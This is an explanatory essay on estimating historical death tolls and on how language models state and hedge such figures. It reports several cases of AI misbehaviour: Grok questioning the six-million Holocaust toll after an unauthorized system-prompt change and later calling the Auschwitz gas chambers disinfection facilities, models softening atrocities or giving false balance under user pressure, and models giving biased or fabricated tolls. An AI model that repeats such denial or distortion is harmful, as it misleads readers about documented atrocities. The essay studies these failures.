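Excess deaths are the deaths that happened minus those that would have happened anyway. They are usually the best measure of how many people a war or famine killed, because they include the victims of hunger and disease, but they require an estimate of normal mortality. The number of people missing from the register requires only subtracting a later count from an earlier one, so for distant periods it is often the only figure available. It also includes children who were never born and people who were living elsewhere.

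### The An Lushan rebellion

In December 755 the Tang dynasty general An Lushan rebelled against the emperor of China, and the war lasted until 763. According to The China Project's *The end of China’s golden age*, some put the death toll as high as 36 million, about one-sixth of the world's population at the time. The psychologist Steven Pinker used this figure when he called the rebellion the greatest calamity in human history.

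The figure of 36 million is the difference between the roughly 52.9 million people Tang officials registered in 755 and the 16.9 million they registered in 764. If everyone missing from the second register had died, the war would have killed 68 per cent of the registered population in just over seven years. That is hard to believe, because most of the fighting was in the north and large areas south of the Yangzi were relatively untouched.

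People could disappear from the registers without dying. Much of the population of the capital, Chang'an, fled before the rebels took it. After the war, regional commanders ruled large areas with little regard for the court, so they had no strong reason to send it complete lists of taxpayers. Suppose that officials had registered 90 per cent of the population in 755, which would make the true total 58.8 million. The estimated loss then depends almost entirely on the share they registered in 764:

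| Share registered in 764 | Population in 764 | Fall since 755 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.8 million | 40.0 million |
| 60% | 28.2 million | 30.6 million |
| 40% | 42.3 million | 16.5 million |
| 30% | 56.3 million | 2.4 million |

These shares are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. Even the correct row would not give the number of excess deaths, because people probably had fewer children during the war.

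Some scholars put more trust in the registers. *Fact or Fiction?* (Deng 2003) defends China's official counts and lists 104 of them between 2 and 1911 CE. Villagers took turns keeping the lists, and officials cross-checked them because taxation and army recruitment depended on them. Deng criticises the demographer John Durand, who in 1960 left out about 70 per cent of the official totals and so got a much smoother population curve. Deng argues that real populations fluctuate, so a sudden fall is no reason to reject a count.

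Deng has a point about smoothing. But his case for the registers depends on a working administration keeping up its routine, which was likely to fail during a civil war that drove the emperor from his capital. He also acknowledges that there is no independent source to check the official figures against. The fall in registration is therefore good evidence that a disaster happened, but it doesn't reliably show how many people died.

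A model that answers "36 million people died" is reporting the fall in the registered population as a death toll. It could report that fall with confidence, but its interval for deaths has to be very wide, with 36 million near the upper end.

### The Great Leap Forward famine

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign, begun in 1958, to industrialise China at great speed and collectivise its farms. It led to a famine that lasted until about 1961. Published estimates of the deaths run from about 15 million to at least 45 million, the figure given by the historian Frank Dikötter. Most of them are estimates of excess deaths, so here the main difficulty is the calculation:

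excess deaths = population × number of years × (actual death rate − normal death rate)

In China's official figures, the death rate was 10.8 per thousand in 1957 and averaged about 16.6 from 1958 to 1961, peaking at 25.4 in 1960. For a population of about 650 million, the difference of 5.8 per thousand over four years comes to about 15 million excess deaths, the bottom of the published range.

Both rates are open to question. If the normal death rate was one per thousand higher or lower than the official figure for 1957, the toll changes by 2.6 million. It changes far more if officials failed to record some deaths. If they recorded only 60 per cent of deaths both before and during the famine, the gap between the true rates is proportionally larger, and the toll rises to 25 million. If recording also got worse during the famine, falling from 60 to 50 per cent, the toll is nearly 40 million.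 It is reasonable to assume that recording got worse, since Deng describes how Mao and his associates systematically fabricated data in these years to make the economy look miraculous.

Births are a further problem. When migration is small, demographers can calculate deaths from two population counts:

deaths = population at the start + births − population at the end

A baby who died within weeks might never have appeared in any record. If a demographer concludes that five million more babies were born than officials recorded, and the population count at the end of the period stays the same, the estimated deaths also rise by five million. A total that includes children whom couples would have conceived in normal years but didn't is an estimate of population loss rather than a death toll.

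Estimates of the famine's death toll are spread throughout the range from 15 to 45 million, unlike the two rival estimates for Easter Island. A model that answers "about 30 million" is therefore giving a sensible central estimate. It is overconfident only if it leaves out the range.

### The same airstrike in two languages

The best experiment on how a language model handles death tolls concerns recent events. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They chose the strikes at random from a widely used dataset of violent events. One was the Israeli strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. They asked about each Israeli strike 50 times in Hebrew and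 50 in Arabic, and about each Turkish strike 50 times in Turkish and 50 in Kurdish.

GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language for both conflicts. It was also more likely in that language to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event.

| Conflict | Average gap between the two languages | Evasive answers, attacker's language | Evasive answers, targeted group's language |
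|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli–Palestinian | 34 ± 11% | 50 (Hebrew) | 7 (Arabic) |
| Turkish–Kurdish | 33 ± 12% | 52 (Turkish) | 0 (Kurdish) |

The 34 per cent gap between the Hebrew and Arabic estimates is their difference divided by their average. The paper's abstract instead describes the Hebrew estimates as 34 per cent lower, and the University of Zurich's press release, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, describes the Arabic ones as 34 per cent higher. If the average is 10 deaths, a 34 per cent gap means 8.3 in Hebrew and 11.7 in Arabic, so the Hebrew figure is 29 per cent lower and the Arabic one 41 per cent higher. The margin of 11 points is one standard error, so the data are compatible with any gap from about 12 to 56 per cent.

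These percentages exclude the evasive answers. Counting each of those as zero deaths would increase the average gap to more than 50 per cent, according to Steinert and Kazenwadel. Using zero seems fair for a flat denial, but an answer about another event is a different kind of error.

Before each question, the researchers told GPT-3.5 that it was an expert in quantitative military history. They chose this prompt because more ordinary instructions, such as telling it to be a helpful assistant, produced too many answers without an exact number. The experiment therefore measures the model's answers under a prompt chosen to produce exact figures, and can't show how often it would have expressed doubt to an ordinary user.

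#### Figures from other events

Steinert and Kazenwadel tested whether the gap arises because each side's press reports different tolls and the model repeats them. They searched Arabic news for reports published on the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after it, excluding totals that combined several strikes. The Arabic news counts matched those in the dataset, which comes largely from international media, so the Arabic press had not exaggerated these tolls. GPT-3.5's figures were significantly higher than the news counts in both Hebrew and Arabic.

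The Hebrew estimates were lower than the Arabic ones and closer to the documented tolls, though still too high. The researchers think that GPT-3.5 failed to match the strikes to their own tolls and instead gave figures from deadlier, better-known attacks or running totals for a whole campaign. Deadly attacks get more coverage, so figures taken from other attacks tend to be too high. They would be highest in the language of the targeted group, whose media cover such attacks most.

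In its Turkish answers to questions about Kurds killed by Turkish airstrikes, GPT-3.5 repeatedly described 13 Turkish soldiers who had died in a cave. The number comes from a different event, in February 2021, when the Kurdish militant group PKK executed 13 Turkish captives.

The evasive answers are probably due more to gaps in press coverage. The researchers found a death count from a Turkish news source for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. That source reported one death, while the dataset has five. A model trained on almost no Turkish text about the other 49 strikes had little basis for giving a number.

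The evidence for borrowing is good but indirect, because nobody traced individual answers to training documents. The match between the Arabic press and the dataset is also weaker confirmation than it seems, since both may rely on the same early reports from hospitals or officials. Still, that would not explain why the model's numbers were so much higher than both.

#### Do newer models still do this?

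Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on a sample of ten strikes per conflict and found the same pattern, with higher average tolls in Arabic and Kurdish and more evasive answers in Hebrew and Turkish. GPT-4 was evasive less often than GPT-3.5 and gave fewer precise numbers. The researchers call this result tentative. Both models are now old, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Both conflicts have an unusually clear language divide, so they are likely places to find such a gap.

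Recent evidence shows a related error in a different task. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed 27 models satellite images and asked whether any buildings were damaged. When all the buildings were intact, the models wrongly reported damage 7.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 12.6 per cent when the question named the place and a disaster had once happened there, and to 21.6 per cent when it also gave the disaster's date. It fell to 2.5 per cent when the question named a place with no well-known disaster. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, naming the disaster's place raised the rate by 12 percentage points.

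The images contained the correct answer, but what the models had learned about a famous event overrode it. The effect was larger for disasters the models had learned more about, so better knowledge does not remove the error and may make it worse. Interpreting satellite images is very different from estimating death tolls, but if the same error occurs with numbers, the riskiest questions are about minor events in famous places, such as a small massacre in a city known for a much larger one.

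The language gap also means that repeating a question in one language shows only part of a model's uncertainty. Fifty answers in Hebrew do not include the higher numbers the model would have given in Arabic. Asking in a second language is an easy way to check whether a toll depends more on the wording than on the event.

### Grok and the Holocaust toll

On 15 May 2025, a user of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok said that mainstream sources gave about six million, but that it was sceptical of this figure without primary evidence because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It added that the scale of the tragedy was undeniable. Czopek (2025) calls the reply unfounded Holocaust denial in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

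That week Grok had also been bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions about baseball and animals. xAI said that early on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

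This modification may also have caused the Holocaust reply, but that is less certain. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had explained the South African answers but had not clarified whether the Holocaust reply was connected. A newsletter article, *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, reports that the company did attribute the reply to the change. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* quotes Grok giving the same explanation.

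Grok's explanation is weak evidence, because a chatbot can't reliably report why it produced an answer, and Grok may have repeated what people on X were already writing about the incident. The explanation is still plausible, because the altered prompt reportedly instructed Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general, which could easily affect an answer about the Holocaust. The Independent found that by the following Sunday Grok was again giving the figure as six million and citing extensive historical evidence.

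The uncertainty about this toll is small. The historian Raul Hilberg calculated 5.1 million, and other detailed studies arrive at about six million. A 90 per cent interval of 5 to 6.3 million would be reasonable. A sceptical model's interval of 1 to 7 million would also contain the established toll, but it would score much worse because its logarithmic width is 1.95 rather than 0.23. Grok's reply was worse than the wide interval because it gave no alternative number and left readers to imagine how far below six million the truth might be.

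In a later incident, in November 2025, Grok falsely claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus. An AFP report, *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, said the post had a million views within days. DW reports that Grok later corrected itself and cited evidence that the gas chambers had killed more than a million people. Unlike the earlier incident, this one has no published explanation involving a changed prompt, so unauthorised edits may not be the whole problem.

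### Softened accounts and false balance

Incidents like these don't show how often models distort well-documented events. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this. They collected 500 events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or movement had promoted. They had five small and medium-sized models write about each event in 11 formats, such as a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the factual account or the revisionist one.

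With neutral requests, the share of texts that failed this test ranged from 10.6 per cent for xAI's Grok-3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral-7B. Few failures were outright denials. Judges gave the most severe rating to only 0.8 to 4.2 per cent of failures, depending on the model, which is at most about one in 75 of all texts. Far more often, the model left out or softened the worst facts, or presented the two accounts as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a state-made famine described as "agricultural difficulties". Texts that soften the facts in this way contain no false numbers and often give no figures at all.

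Factuality varied considerably by format. Fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages were the most factual, and social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches were the least. Asking for a fact check will probably produce a more reliable toll than asking for a speech.

When the researchers explicitly asked for the revisionist version, failures rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent. These failures partly reflect models following instructions, and a person who asks for propaganda knows what they are getting. But readers who later come across the text may not know that someone asked for it.

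Grok-3-mini had the best result on neutral requests, although its developer's chatbot had given a reply questioning the Holocaust toll. This supports the view that the instructions given to Grok on X caused that reply, rather than something the underlying model had learned, but only weakly, because Grok-3-mini is a smaller model than the one on X.

The percentages are rough. For GPT-4.1 mini, one judge found 8 per cent of the neutral answers non-factual and another found 28 per cent, though the judges largely agreed on which models were better. Their majority verdict matched that of human raters in 86 per cent of a sample of 30 texts. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts. The study scored narratives rather than numbers, so we can't tell from it how many answers gave a wrong toll.

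Users can also elicit false balance without asking for denial. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested requests for "both sides" of documented atrocities, or for help with something "purely academic". It reports failure rates of 13 to 20 per cent for most configurations without such pressure, and 87 to 100 per cent with it for the five most affected. In one test message, the user wants the word "genocide" removed from a summary about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys in July 1995, and wants the matter presented as an open question among scholars.

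Language matters here too, as it did for the airstrikes. Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Copilot with 333 prompts about the Holocaust in Ukraine, written in English, Ukrainian and Russian. *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk about the results. The chatbots agreed with expert opinion less than half the time in seven of the nine combinations of chatbot and language, and accuracy was generally lower in Ukrainian and Russian than in English. Bard was the most accurate in English and Ukrainian, but it added false details to more than half its answers in every language. A chatbot can therefore get the main point right and still add invented details, which may include numbers.

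Makhortykh presented these results in June 2026, but the tests date from September 2023, so they describe chatbots that companies have long since replaced.

### When independent records converge

A model is right to give both sides of the dispute over Roman Italy's population, but it misleads readers if it does the same for whether the Holocaust killed about six million Jews. A better way to tell such cases apart is to check whether independent records converge. The number of people who disagree can't settle it, since any crank can add to that number. Records are independent if different people made them for different purposes, so that a mistake or lie in one would not recur in the others.

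Convergence matters because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose three methods each give a toll that could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way. If their errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of the three results reduces the uncertainty:

combined factor = exp(ln 1.5 ÷ √3) ≈ 1.26

If all three methods rely on the same register, the factor stays at 1.5 no matter how many books repeat the result. A figure copied from one source to another should therefore count only once.

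Historians of the Holocaust can compare German records of deportations and shootings with population counts from before and after the war and with lists of victims' names. The perpetrators, census officials and compilers of the lists made these records for very different purposes, but the resulting totals differ by only about a fifth. Someone who rejects the figure has to explain why all of these records would be wrong in the same direction, and Grok's remark about political manipulation included no such explanation.

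The An Lushan figure of 36 million comes from a single series of registers, and nobody has a second source that could show how many of the missing people died. A model should therefore express doubt about the figure.

The Great Leap Forward is in between. Researchers can compare death registers, several censuses and a 1982 survey in which women reported the children they had borne. These sources all show that a famine killed millions of people, but they are consistent with totals from 15 to 45 million. Researchers dispute the toll within that range, but claiming that hardly anyone starved is denial. A model should not extend its interval down to zero because some people make that claim.

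One objection to the test is that it favours perpetrators who destroy their records or never keep any. A massacre in a region without registers may leave only the memories of a few survivors, and a careless reader could conclude that it probably did not happen. But missing records widen the range in both directions and do not make a low toll more likely. The survivors' accounts may also agree well enough to establish that the massacre took place, even if not how many people died. A model can then assign a high probability to the event and a wide range to the death toll, and its answer should state the two separately.

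## What a hedge tells the reader

A hedge is any wording, range, rounding or refusal that signals uncertainty about a figure. The answer "Perhaps 54 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, though estimates vary" has two. "Perhaps" seems to describe the model's own uncertainty, while "estimates vary" describes disagreement among historians. A reader may also take either phrase as a sign of how often such answers are right, which depends on the model's track record.

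A model's uncertainty about a figure is separate from disagreement among historians. A model can be sure that historians disagree. A good model asked a hundred times whether scholars agree on the population of the Americas in 1492 will correctly answer "no" every time. A model can also be unsure of a settled figure. No school of historians disputes the order of magnitude of Italy's 1881 census, but a small model might give 12 million for the peninsula on one attempt and 16 million on the next. If it adds that "historians disagree", it presents a gap in its training as a dispute among scholars.

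A model's track record can give reason for doubt even when its answers are consistent and scholars agree on the figure. Afolabi and colleagues found that even the strongest models got only 28 or 29 per cent of the Nigerian statistics in their test right. Suppose a model gives the same wrong figure for one of these statistics every time, and no scholar disputes the published number. Anyone who knew the test results would still expect an error. That warning has to come from outside testing, because the model's consistency can't provide it.

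If the model's answer about Italy's population in 1881 is hedged, a reader can look up the census, but a reader who looks up the population of the Americas in 1492 will find only the same disagreement among published estimates.

### Faithful hedging

A hedge is faithful if the strength of the wording matches the model's own uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this for 16 models on 10 sets of questions, in subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. Their method has four steps:

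1. Split the model's answer into separate assertions.
2. Have another model rate how certain each assertion would sound to a reader, from 0 to 1. This is its decisiveness.
3. Have the first model answer the question 20 more times. Its confidence in an assertion is the share of these answers that support it, with unclear cases counting as half.
4. Calculate faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

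Suppose a model answers that the Roman Empire's population peaked in the second century, at 60 million. Both assertions sound fully certain, so each has a decisiveness of 1. If all 20 further answers support the date but only 8 support the number, the gaps are 0 and 0.6, and faithfulness is 0.7. Wording the number more cautiously, with a decisiveness of 0.4, would raise faithfulness to 1.

The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model can't do well just because most of the questions are easy for it. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost fully certain even when their answers varied widely. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages somewhat, to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each model and set of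 questions.

Methods designed to match confidence to the facts did not reliably help, and two of them cut four models' scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A developer who improves a model's calibration against an answer key may therefore make its wording less faithful.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a standing instruction that tells the model it is highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. On one set of general-knowledge questions, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Instructions that gave the phrases without calling the model self-aware raised it to 0.68 or 0.69. In 83 per cent of cases, human raters preferred the full instruction's answers to those from a simple request to express uncertainty.

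A model can also score well by hedging every assertion equally. If it gave each one a decisiveness of 0.5, its average gap would be 0.25 and it would also score 0.75. A better sign is whether a model hedges more where it is less consistent. Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across the sets of questions, using the simple prompts, and found a rank correlation below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

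These models are now old, but the problem has not gone away. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. The measurements have improved. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judge to score each step of a model's written reasoning. The judge's ratings of short texts had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for the judge in *MetaFaith*.

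An answer can reflect a model's confidence perfectly and still be false, so *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) separates faithful hedging from calibration against the facts. If a model gives the Roman Empire's population as "61.4 million" 20 times out of 20, its confidence counts as 1, and stating the number without a hedge is perfectly faithful, even if the evidence for it is weak.

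### Questions with several defensible answers

Researchers often predict a model's errors from how much its answers vary, assuming that a model that keeps changing its answer is more likely to be wrong. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six uncertainty measures on five models and found that the measures predict errors much less well when a question has several plausible answers. One of their examples is "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The answer key accepts both yes and no, because Roman institutions collapsed but learning flourished in the Islamic world and under the Carolingian kings. A model that answers yes half the time and no the other half looks very uncertain, although all its answers are acceptable.

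Taking ambiguity into account made errors easier to predict, even on a popular set of trivia questions that supposedly have one answer each. About 16 per cent of those questions are in fact ambiguous.

A model should first clarify an ambiguous question, such as one about "the literacy rate in Qing China", but should hedge or search if it has never learned the rate. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model's answers are a poor guide to whether the problem is ambiguity or ignorance. A model that knows little about China might answer "20 per cent" whether literacy means reading a book or knowing a few hundred characters, which would hide the ambiguity. It might also give different rates for two paraphrases of the same definition, which would make the question look more ambiguous than it is.

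An alternative method has a model list the possible readings of a question, group those that mean the same thing and measure how many distinct readings remain, without answering any of them. It detected ambiguous questions slightly better than methods that use answers, scoring 63.3 against 60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It is still a weak detector, but it took much less compute to run.

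The question "How many people, including slaves, lived in mainland Italy in 14 CE?" has only one reading, but a model that knows the literature thoroughly can still find two incompatible answers in it. Nahum and colleagues leave such questions out of their analysis. Asking a model to list the question's possible readings would produce one entry and wrongly suggest that there was nothing to hedge. For a contested quantity, it is more useful to ask for the published answers and the assumptions behind them.

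Many tests of conflicting evidence don't fit this case either, because one side is known to be wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), for instance, builds its conflicts around wrong options from multiple-choice questions. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) is closer to the historian's problem, since its questions come from fact-checking material with evidence on both sides. Under its guidelines, annotators should write conflicting answers separately instead of combining them, which is good advice for Roman Italy too.

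*Hidden Commitment* (2026) distinguishes answers that mention a conflict and leave it open from answers that mention it but still favor one side. "Historians disagree, but the total was probably about 6 million" favors one side openly, so a reader can object. The preference becomes a problem when it is hidden. For example, a model might describe both counts of Roman Italy fairly and then, two paragraphs later, use 6 million to work out what share of the population served in the army.

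### Adverbs, rounding and ranges

The form of a hedge limits what it can convey. The table uses the population of the Americas in 1492 as an example.

| Form | Example | What it conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | "Probably 54 million" | Some doubt about the number | How far off the number may be |
| Rounding | "50 million" | That the later digits are unknown | Any error larger than the rounding |
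| Bare range | "8 to 112 million" | That the answer could vary widely | Whose range it is, and how probable |
| Range with named sources | "From 8.4 million (Kroeber) to 112.5 million (Dobyns)" | That scholars disagree, and which ones | Which estimate has better support |
| Refusal | "Nobody knows" | That no reliable count exists | Everything the evidence rules out |

There is good evidence that readers notice verbal hedges. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hedges made people more cautious, helped them judge a model's credibility and improved their results when working with AI. But a phrase does not correspond to one exact probability, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents the confidence a phrase expresses as a distribution. Liu and colleagues also note that the use of hedging words differs across cultures and languages.

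Adverbs such as "probably" are also unclear when they qualify a single number. The Americas almost certainly did not have exactly 54 million inhabitants, so a reader who sees "probably 54 million" has to guess how close the true number must be for the claim to count as right. "Probably between 40 and 80 million" avoids this because the true number is either in that range or outside it.

Rounding can express only small errors. If "60 million" means 60 to the nearest ten million, it covers 55 to 65 million, or about 8 per cent either way, while historians of the ancient world often disagree by a factor of two. A reader may also miss the hedge, because a round number could be a crude guess or a good estimate that happens to end in zeros. Unrounded figures mislead by implying too much precision. Taken literally, "61.4 million" means that the figure is accurate to within 50,000 people.

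A range given without explanation shows how uncertain an estimate is, but it can lead readers to take the middle as the best guess, even in cases like Roman Italy, where neither main side of the debate accepts a middle figure.

Named sources make a range much easier to check. A reader who learns that the low figure is Kroeber's can look up how he reached it and decide how much weight it deserves. This works only if the sources are real. Smith and colleagues' tests of scholarly references suggest that models are least reliable on topics with the fewest publications, where readers most need help. A list of names can make an outdated estimate seem as credible as a current one, so the model should also indicate which figures scholars now favour.

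### Is "8 to 112 million" a hedge or a quotation?

Suppose someone asks a model how many people lived in the Americas in 1492, and it replies that estimates range from 8 to 112 million. The person then asks for a 90 per cent interval, and the model gives 50 to 60 million.

The two answers are logically compatible. The first correctly describes what historians have published, while the second describes the population itself, and someone can know about a dispute and still be confident about who is right. But if that explains the two answers, the first only reported historians' estimates, and a reader who took "8 to 112 million" as a measure of the model's own uncertainty would have been badly misled.

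The interval also looks far too narrow. If Koch and colleagues' totals roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about one in six of them lies between 50 and 60 million. Nobody can show that the interval is wrong without knowing the true number, but one can check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

A 90 per cent interval with equal tails leaves a 5 per cent chance of a higher number. Any population above 90 million is also above 60 million, so

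P(more than 90 million) ≤ P(more than 60 million) = 5%

If the model, in a new conversation, gives a 15 per cent chance that the population exceeded 90 million, the two answers can't both express the same beliefs. The same test works for any uncounted population:

1. Ask for a 90 per cent interval with a 5 per cent chance on each side.
2. In a new conversation, choose a threshold above the interval and ask how likely it is that the true number was higher.
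3. If the answer is more than 5 per cent, the model is inconsistent, and the excess is the smallest change that could reconcile the two answers.
4. Repeat with a threshold below the interval, asking how likely a lower number is.

Published estimates make good thresholds. Ninety million is the bottom of Dobyns's range, so asking whether the population was above ninety million tests how much probability the model assigns to the high estimates it cited.

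A related check is to ask a model for 50, 90 and 99 per cent intervals to see whether it just repeats the published range. If it answers "8 to 112 million" each time, it is quoting, because a number can't have both a 50 and a 99 per cent chance of lying in the same range. GPT-4o mini's nearly flat coverage in *FermiEval* suggests that this happens.

Asking the same question again can also expose a contradiction. If a model gives a 90 per cent interval of 40 to 50 million in one conversation and 55 to 65 million in another, the intervals do not overlap, so their probabilities would add up to an impossible 180 per cent. Two 90 per cent intervals that do overlap are consistent only if the overlap holds at least 80 per cent of the probability.

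One objection is that the questions may change the answers. Mentioning 90 million could lead the model to assign a higher probability to a large population, in which case a failed test would show suggestibility rather than hidden doubt. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the thresholds and by asking the reverse question, how likely it is that the population was 90 million or less. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, though testers should ignore small discrepancies because models tend to give round percentages.

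A model can pass all these checks and still be overconfident. A 2 per cent chance of a population above 90 million is consistent with its interval of 50 to 60 million, but both answers may be wrong. The checks can detect a difference between a model's stated and actual uncertainty, but they can't establish that its actual uncertainty is appropriate.

Such checks may eventually require fewer questions. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained small auxiliary models on the internal state of Llama-2-7B just before it continued a series of numbers. The auxiliary models could predict, from that state alone, the median and spread of the answers Llama-2-7B would give over 100 attempts. Researchers could compare such a spread with the interval a model states. But Llama-2-7B is an old model, the study used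 time series, and a spread of answers is not quite the same as uncertainty.

### Refusing or estimating

A model that lacks a figure can also decline to give one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and the humanities, measures how often models guess instead:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

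In autumn 2026 leading models differed very widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the rates for OpenAI's models, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
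| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8 per cent, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The test therefore also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent. So the model with the most knowledge still guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer. Net scores have risen a great deal, though. In the test's first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's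 *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Under the net score, a model with a probability p of being right gains 2p − 1 on average by answering and nothing by refusing, so it should answer only if p is above one half. This is sensible for a question with one short answer. For the population of the Roman Empire, the result depends on how close an answer must be to count as right. If only the exact number counts, p is practically zero and the model should always refuse. If anything within a factor of 1.5 of the true number counts, p may well be above one half.

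Questions about quantities also let a model answer with a range, which most trivia questions don't. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) accepts a refusal only if the evidence does not support an answer. By that standard, refusals should be rare for historical populations, because even poor evidence usually rules out some numbers. Nobody counted the inhabitants of Easter Island in 1722, but neither camp of scholars argues for 100,000. A model that says only "nobody knows" doesn't tell the reader that 100,000 is less plausible than 3,000. With death tolls, a refusal can even seem to cast doubt on whether the killing took place.

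Refusing to give an estimate makes more sense when the model has learned almost nothing about a society. If it answered "20,000 to 2 million" for an obscure kingdom, the reader would probably assume that some scholar had worked this out. A more useful answer is "I have no reliable estimate for this kingdom, though specialists may have published one," because it makes the model's ignorance clear without implying that scholars do or don't have an estimate.

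## How weak figures spread

A published population figure can have no evidence behind it. For Burma, the record before the twentieth century consists of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. Yet the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives population figures for Burma as far back as 400 BCE. Economists, climate researchers and websites have reused the atlas's figures for decades, often without its warnings.

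### The 1978 atlas

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were frank about how little they knew: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They based their totals for Poland before the fourteenth century on general ideas about likely population densities. They also printed totals for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, for periods before the nineteenth century, although they saw nothing to base a calculation on.

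In a 2023 critique of the atlas, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane worked out how its compilers had filled the gaps. Sometimes they started from the first census and worked backwards, which can succeed where the records are good. The historians Wrigley and Schofield used estimates of births, deaths and migration to get from England's 1841 census back to 1541, but few other countries have such records.

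McEvedy and Jones also believed the world's population had grown along a smooth rising curve, and they preferred totals that fitted it. Where they knew nothing about a country, they often gave it the growth rate of a similar one. In the atlas, 35 per cent of the countries with figures for both 1 and 1000 CE double their population between those dates. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900.

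Such patterns can hide real changes. The atlas shows England's population growing by 750,000 between 1600 and 1650 and by the same amount between 1650 and 1700. According to Wrigley and Schofield, the population of England and Wales fell slightly in the second period.

### What economists did with it

Some of the papers that use the atlas are among the most cited in economics. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson published one in 2002 that had more than 5,000 citations by the end of 2021. A 2001 paper of theirs had more than 15,000, but Guinnane does not object to it, because it uses only figures from 1900 onwards and most of those come from censuses.

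Guinnane's first objection to the others is circularity. Economists who lack figures for a country's output often use its population as a proxy, but McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from the kind of economy they thought a country had. A researcher who uses their number for medieval Poland to measure the Polish economy therefore gets back their opinion of that economy, Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation. The economist Angus Maddison, whose own database is a standard source, preferred the atlas's African figures to older ones because the atlas "assumed a more dynamic growth process", but he had no independent evidence for that growth.

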